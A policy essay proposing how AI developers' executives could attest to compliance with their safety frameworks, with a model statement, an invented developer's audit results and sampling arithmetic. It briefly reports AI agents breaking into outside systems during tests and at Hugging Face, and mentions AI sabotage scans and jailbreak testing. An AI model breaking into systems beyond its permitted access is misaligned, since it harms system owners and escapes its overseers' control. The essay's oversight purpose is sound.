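Requiring too many signatures would turn them into a formality, as happened with Britain's staff certificates. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that METR does not present as its recommendation, has developers run light tests whenever the effective computing power used to train a model doubles, before new teams get access to the model, and before the model gets new tools. These are sensible times to test a model, but they occur too often for executives to sign each time. Executives could sign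 only for new models and for what the FRONTIER Act calls a "substantial modification", a change large enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

After a serious incident, the company should file a third kind of statement, as a brokerage must before a clearing house reconnects it. The statement would describe what went wrong, what the company has repaired and whether its last attestation was inaccurate.

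The attestation should also cover models that only the company's staff use. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests, and an attestation limited to released products would not have covered any of those incidents. A developer may have hundreds of experimental versions, and testing each one against every commitment would be impractical, so it could concentrate on the most capable models and those with internet access, and state this limit in the attestation.

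The statement also has to cover the commitments as they stood throughout the year. Otherwise a company could delete a commitment it hadn't met in the week before signing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. An attestation could list every commitment the company had weakened or removed during the year.

### Lawyers' wording and box-ticking

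Lawyers will try to soften any statement that a court might read. An AI regulator could prescribe the exact wording, as the SEC did for Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, and let the company describe any problems in an annex.

Lawyers could still soften the commitments themselves. Homewood and colleagues cite a policy under which Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on a model. They suggest specifying what would trigger a consultation, and having reviewers flag commitments that are too vague to assess. An attestation could count every such commitment as untested, which would make vague promises look bad. Companies might respond by promising less, so a regulator would also need to set a minimum. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set that minimum.

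Precise commitments can still lead to box-ticking. Homewood and colleagues give an example of how a reviewer could assess whether a company keeps its safety case accurate after a model's release. They list five sample controls that the reviewer could mark "yes" or "no", including two designated monitors and a meeting after each release. A company could get five "yes" marks even if its monitors read nothing. A better test would be to insert an outdated result into the safety case and see whether the monitors notice it. This would show whether the controls are effective as well as implemented, and the attestation should count only effective controls as successes.

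A reasonable compromise between allowing and forbidding a knowledge qualifier is for signers to state both that they believe the facts are true and that they have made reasonable inquiries, as the rule for clearing houses' compliance officers implies.

### What evidence should the signers have?

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four tiers. They place management's signed statements in the lowest tier, with organisation charts and press releases, because these describe how a company intends to govern itself. A review that used only this tier would give limited assurance about what staff actually do. The higher tiers include emails approving a decision, interviews with staff, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

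The signers therefore need a file of better evidence. For each commitment, the file should contain the test date, model version, method, number of checks, result and tester's name. New York requires firms to keep similar evidence for five years. AI developers may need to keep theirs longer, since a model could cause harm years after its release. The FRONTIER Act would require them to keep audit reports for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

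A company might react by writing less down. To discourage this, the rule could treat a commitment as untested if the file contained no record of a test, even if staff remembered one.

The people who run the controls would provide sub-certifications. Knight's chief executive had eight, but they were of little use because nobody had asked what the firm's controls might miss. A sub-certification from an AI engineer should state what the engineer did not test and what could go wrong that no control would stop. The developer should ask its suppliers the same questions and test their most important answers itself, as Anthropic's experience with Irregular suggests.

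### Who should check the statement?

Internal auditors know the company and can review confidential information with little risk of a leak, but most AI developers' frameworks don't provide for internal audits. Outside assessors are more independent, but few are qualified. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for their experience of compliance reviews and poorly for their knowledge of AI. They give evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research the opposite ratings. One option they suggest is to hire both an accounting firm and an evaluation firm.

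Demand for assessors will grow soon. From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must have yearly audits by people with demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. OpenAI has backed the third-party reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would require the GAO to report every year on the supply and independence of the organisations licensed to do these reviews, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

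In the meantime, developers could use scarce specialists more efficiently. An ordinary security auditor can check who has access to a model or whether the right person approved a release, so specialists could concentrate on questions such as whether a biological weapons test was difficult enough. Every year, assessors could also examine the most dangerous areas and a random quarter of the other commitments. If a company broke one of those other commitments, assessors would have about a 68% chance of examining that commitment at least once in four years (1 - 0.75⁴). Swift already picks some of its users at random for external assessment.

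Assessors also create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. To reduce this risk, they suggest reading rooms and a record of every file a reviewer opens. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could stop its auditor from copying documents or taking notes. Such limits are reasonable for instructions for bypassing a safeguard, but a company could also use them to obstruct an audit, so the assessor should have to list the limits in its report. An assessor that also sells the company other services, such as model evaluations, has a reason to be lenient and should not check that company's attestation.

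### What should happen when a company admits a failure?

The form should let the company report failures, as New York's and TARGET's forms do, because a form that only lets companies report full compliance encourages false reports. Reporting a failure should not automatically stop all the company's work. Homewood and colleagues discuss delaying some development or release decisions until the company complies in key areas. For example, a developer whose safeguards against hacking had failed might have to postpone a model that is good at hacking, but a late report need not delay anything.

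Admissions can be costly in court even if the regulator is lenient. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lawyer who knows of that case will probably advise a client to admit as little as possible. Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using the confidential annex as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. This would encourage candour, but some victims would find it harder to win compensation.

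The penalty for an admitted failing has to be well below the expected penalty for a hidden one, or companies will have a reason to stay silent. Anthropic's proposal includes a 30-day right to correct violations, which is a good way to treat failings a company has reported. But the proposal does not limit the right to those failings, so a company might be able to make a false statement and correct it only after somebody noticed. A better rule would give a company time to fix failings it had disclosed, but not those it had knowingly concealed.

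The main sanction for signers would be a civil penalty for failing to make reasonable inquiries, as it was in the case of Paul Davis of Wilson-Davis. Criminal penalties should apply only to deliberate lies. Broader criminal liability would deter careful people from becoming head of safety, and the HealthSouth case suggests that prosecutors would rarely win.

### Staff who disagree

Employees may know that a statement is wrong before the signers do. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Homewood and colleagues write that employees might keep quiet in front of a reviewer because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or own shares that would lose value if a problem delayed a release.

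California's SB 53 already lets employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for disclosing catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But this protection helps employees only after the company has punished them, and it requires them to come forward on their own.

An attestation process could make disagreement routine by letting anyone who had run or tested a control, including contractors, attach a written objection. The company would have to forward every objection to the regulator, without the writer's name if the writer preferred, and the signers would attest that they had left none out. Some objections would be trivial or mistaken, but reading them would take the regulator a few hours, which would be worthwhile if one of them described a test that never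 finished. Staff should also be able to write to the regulator directly, in case they don't trust the company to pass on their objections.

### A model statement

The draft below combines these choices. Its account of how the signers checked comes from SB 1047, and its confirmation that the company has followed its own framework comes from Anthropic's proposal. The rest is new, and a lawyer would certainly want to improve it.

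> 1. This statement covers every frontier model that we trained, used or released between [date] and [date], including models that only our staff used.
> 2. Our safety framework contained [number] commitments in this period. Annex A lists them all, including any that we weakened or removed.
> 3. People who do not run our controls tested [number] of these commitments. They found no failure in [number] and at least one failure in [number]. Nobody adequately tested the other [number].
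> 4. Annex B describes each test and failure, and says when we will fix each failure. It also explains why nobody adequately tested the remaining commitments and when we will test them.
> 5. We asked the people responsible for each commitment what the tests might have missed. Annex B includes their answers.
> 6. Annex C contains every written objection that staff and contractors submitted.
> 7. *(Chief executive only)* I gave the head of safety the staff, money and authority they requested, except for the refusals listed in Annex D.
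> 8. We have made reasonable inquiries and believe that this statement is accurate and complete. If we learn that it is wrong, we will correct it within 30 days.
> 9. This statement does not mean that our models are safe. Our tests may have missed rare failures, and our framework may not cover every danger.

Each clause deals with a particular way in which a statement could mislead:

| Clause | What it is meant to prevent |
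|---|---|
| 1. Models and dates | A company leaving out a dangerous model because it has not released it |
| 2. All commitments | A company deleting a commitment that it is about to break |
| 3. Three counts | Readers assuming that an untested commitment is a kept one |
| 4. Failures and dates | A company reporting "three failures" without revealing that one was serious |
| 5. Questions to staff | Signers relying on tests that overlooked an obvious problem, as at Knight |
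| 6. Objections | Managers filtering out bad news before it reaches the signers or the regulator |
| 7. Resources | A chief executive blaming the head of safety for a lack of testers |
| 8. Inquiry and correction | Deliberate ignorance, and errors that stay on file for months, as at MORSECORP |
| 9. Limits | Customers treating a clean statement as a guarantee |

### Forty commitments

Suppose that Fernhill, an invented developer, has a framework with 40 commitments. By the end of 2026 its internal auditors have tested 37. They found no exception in 34 and failures in three. They have not been able to test the last three. Fernhill's chief executive would like to reassure customers, and her staff offer her four statements:

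| Statement | May she sign it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We complied with our safety framework in 2026." | No | Fernhill broke three commitments |
| "We complied with our framework in all material respects." | No | One failure was serious, and nobody knows about the three untested commitments |
| "To the best of my knowledge, we kept 37 of our 40 commitments." | No | She has evidence for only 34 |
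| "We tested 37 of our 40 commitments. We found no failure in 34 and at least one failure in three. Nobody adequately tested the other three." | Yes, if she also discloses the details | It matches the evidence |

The auditors' report doesn't support the third statement's claim that Fernhill kept 37 commitments, because 37 is the number the auditors tested. This statement is still the most tempting, since the number appears in the report and she could sign it sincerely, knowing of only three broken commitments.

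She would have to disclose details of six commitments, most of which resemble items in METR's template:

| Commitment | Result | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers must prove their identity before using the model's advanced hacking abilities | Failed: 212 customers of a reseller got access without a check, over 18 days | The whole failure, because Fernhill has repaired it | The reseller's name and the customers' activity |
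| AI agents get only the permissions they need | Failed: 4 of 60 agents had too many | One failure in internal access, with a repair date | Which systems the agents could alter |
| Staff run danger tests whenever training computing power doubles | Failed: one of five tests was three weeks late | The whole failure | The results of the late test |
| Security measures stop most attackers from stealing the model | Untested: outside testers start in February | One untested security commitment, with the date of the test | The testing plan |
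| An alarm can stop a training run within ten minutes | Untested: nobody has run a drill | That there has been no drill | How the alarm works |
| Staff scan the company's code every month for sabotage by AI models | Untested: staff remember the scans but kept no records | That there are no records | What the scans should detect |

A summary such as "85% of commitments met" would be arithmetically correct (34 of 40), but it would give the late test the same weight as the 212 customers. TARGET's grading likewise gives its fifteen requirements equal weight. The summary would also count a missing drill the same as a failed one, even though the alarm might work.

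Fernhill can sign a yearly statement that lists these failures. A regulator might still stop it from releasing a model that is better at hacking until an assessor had confirmed that the identity check now worked for every reseller. The late test would probably deserve no more than a warning.

Preparing the statement could also improve the numbers honestly. If the chief executive read a draft in November, she could order an alarm drill and learn the result the same day. If the alarm worked, she could report 35 commitments without a known failure. If it didn't, she would have to report four failures, but Fernhill would know that it could not stop a training run in time.

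### What sixty clean checks can show

Even the 34 commitments without a known failure need some caution. Suppose that the auditors checked a random sample of 60 cases for each one and found nothing wrong. If a control really fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent checks all come out clean is

(1 - *p*)ⁿ.

With a true failure rate of 5%, 60 checks would all be clean only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). At 95% confidence, the auditors can therefore rule out failure rates above about 5% but not lower ones. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean checks:

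| Random checks, all clean | Highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3 million | About one in a million |

A control that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing all 60 checks. If every one of Fernhill's 34 apparently sound controls failed at that rate, about 19 of them would still pass all 60.

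For many commitments this is acceptable. If 1% of danger reports reach a manager a day late, probably nobody gets hurt. But suppose a filter receives 100,000 requests a year for help with a biological weapon. A failure rate of 0.1%, which even 3,000 clean checks could not rule out, would let 100 through, and one might be enough. Attackers also look for a weak point and then use it repeatedly, rather than choosing their requests at random.

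Sampling would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents too. A reviewer who picked 60 of the 141,006 test runs at random would have had about a 0.3% chance of including any of the six that mattered. To have a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts, and they would still have had to recognise the intrusion. Testing the internet connection directly would have been far quicker.

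Rare and severe failures therefore call for tests designed around a particular danger. For example, METR's template has developers verify that thousands of hours of attacks cannot produce a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests. This test is much more demanding than 60 random checks, but it doesn't provide a percentage because nobody knows how the testers' skill compares with a future attacker's. The annex should describe both kinds of test and never combine them into one score.

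A clean statement could still falsely reassure customers. Clause 9 includes a warning, but people tend to skip standard warnings, and a company's advertisements might mention 40 kept commitments without the warning. The regulator could require the company to print the highest plausible failure rate next to each clean result. For example, the company could write "No failures in 60 checks, so up to 5% may fail", which is harder to misread than "passed".

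Even if an executive correctly attested that a developer had kept every commitment, that would not show that the commitments were strong enough. Fernhill could keep all 40 of its commitments even if none of them covered a new danger. Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether commitments are strong enough to a separate adequacy review, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to independent verifiers.
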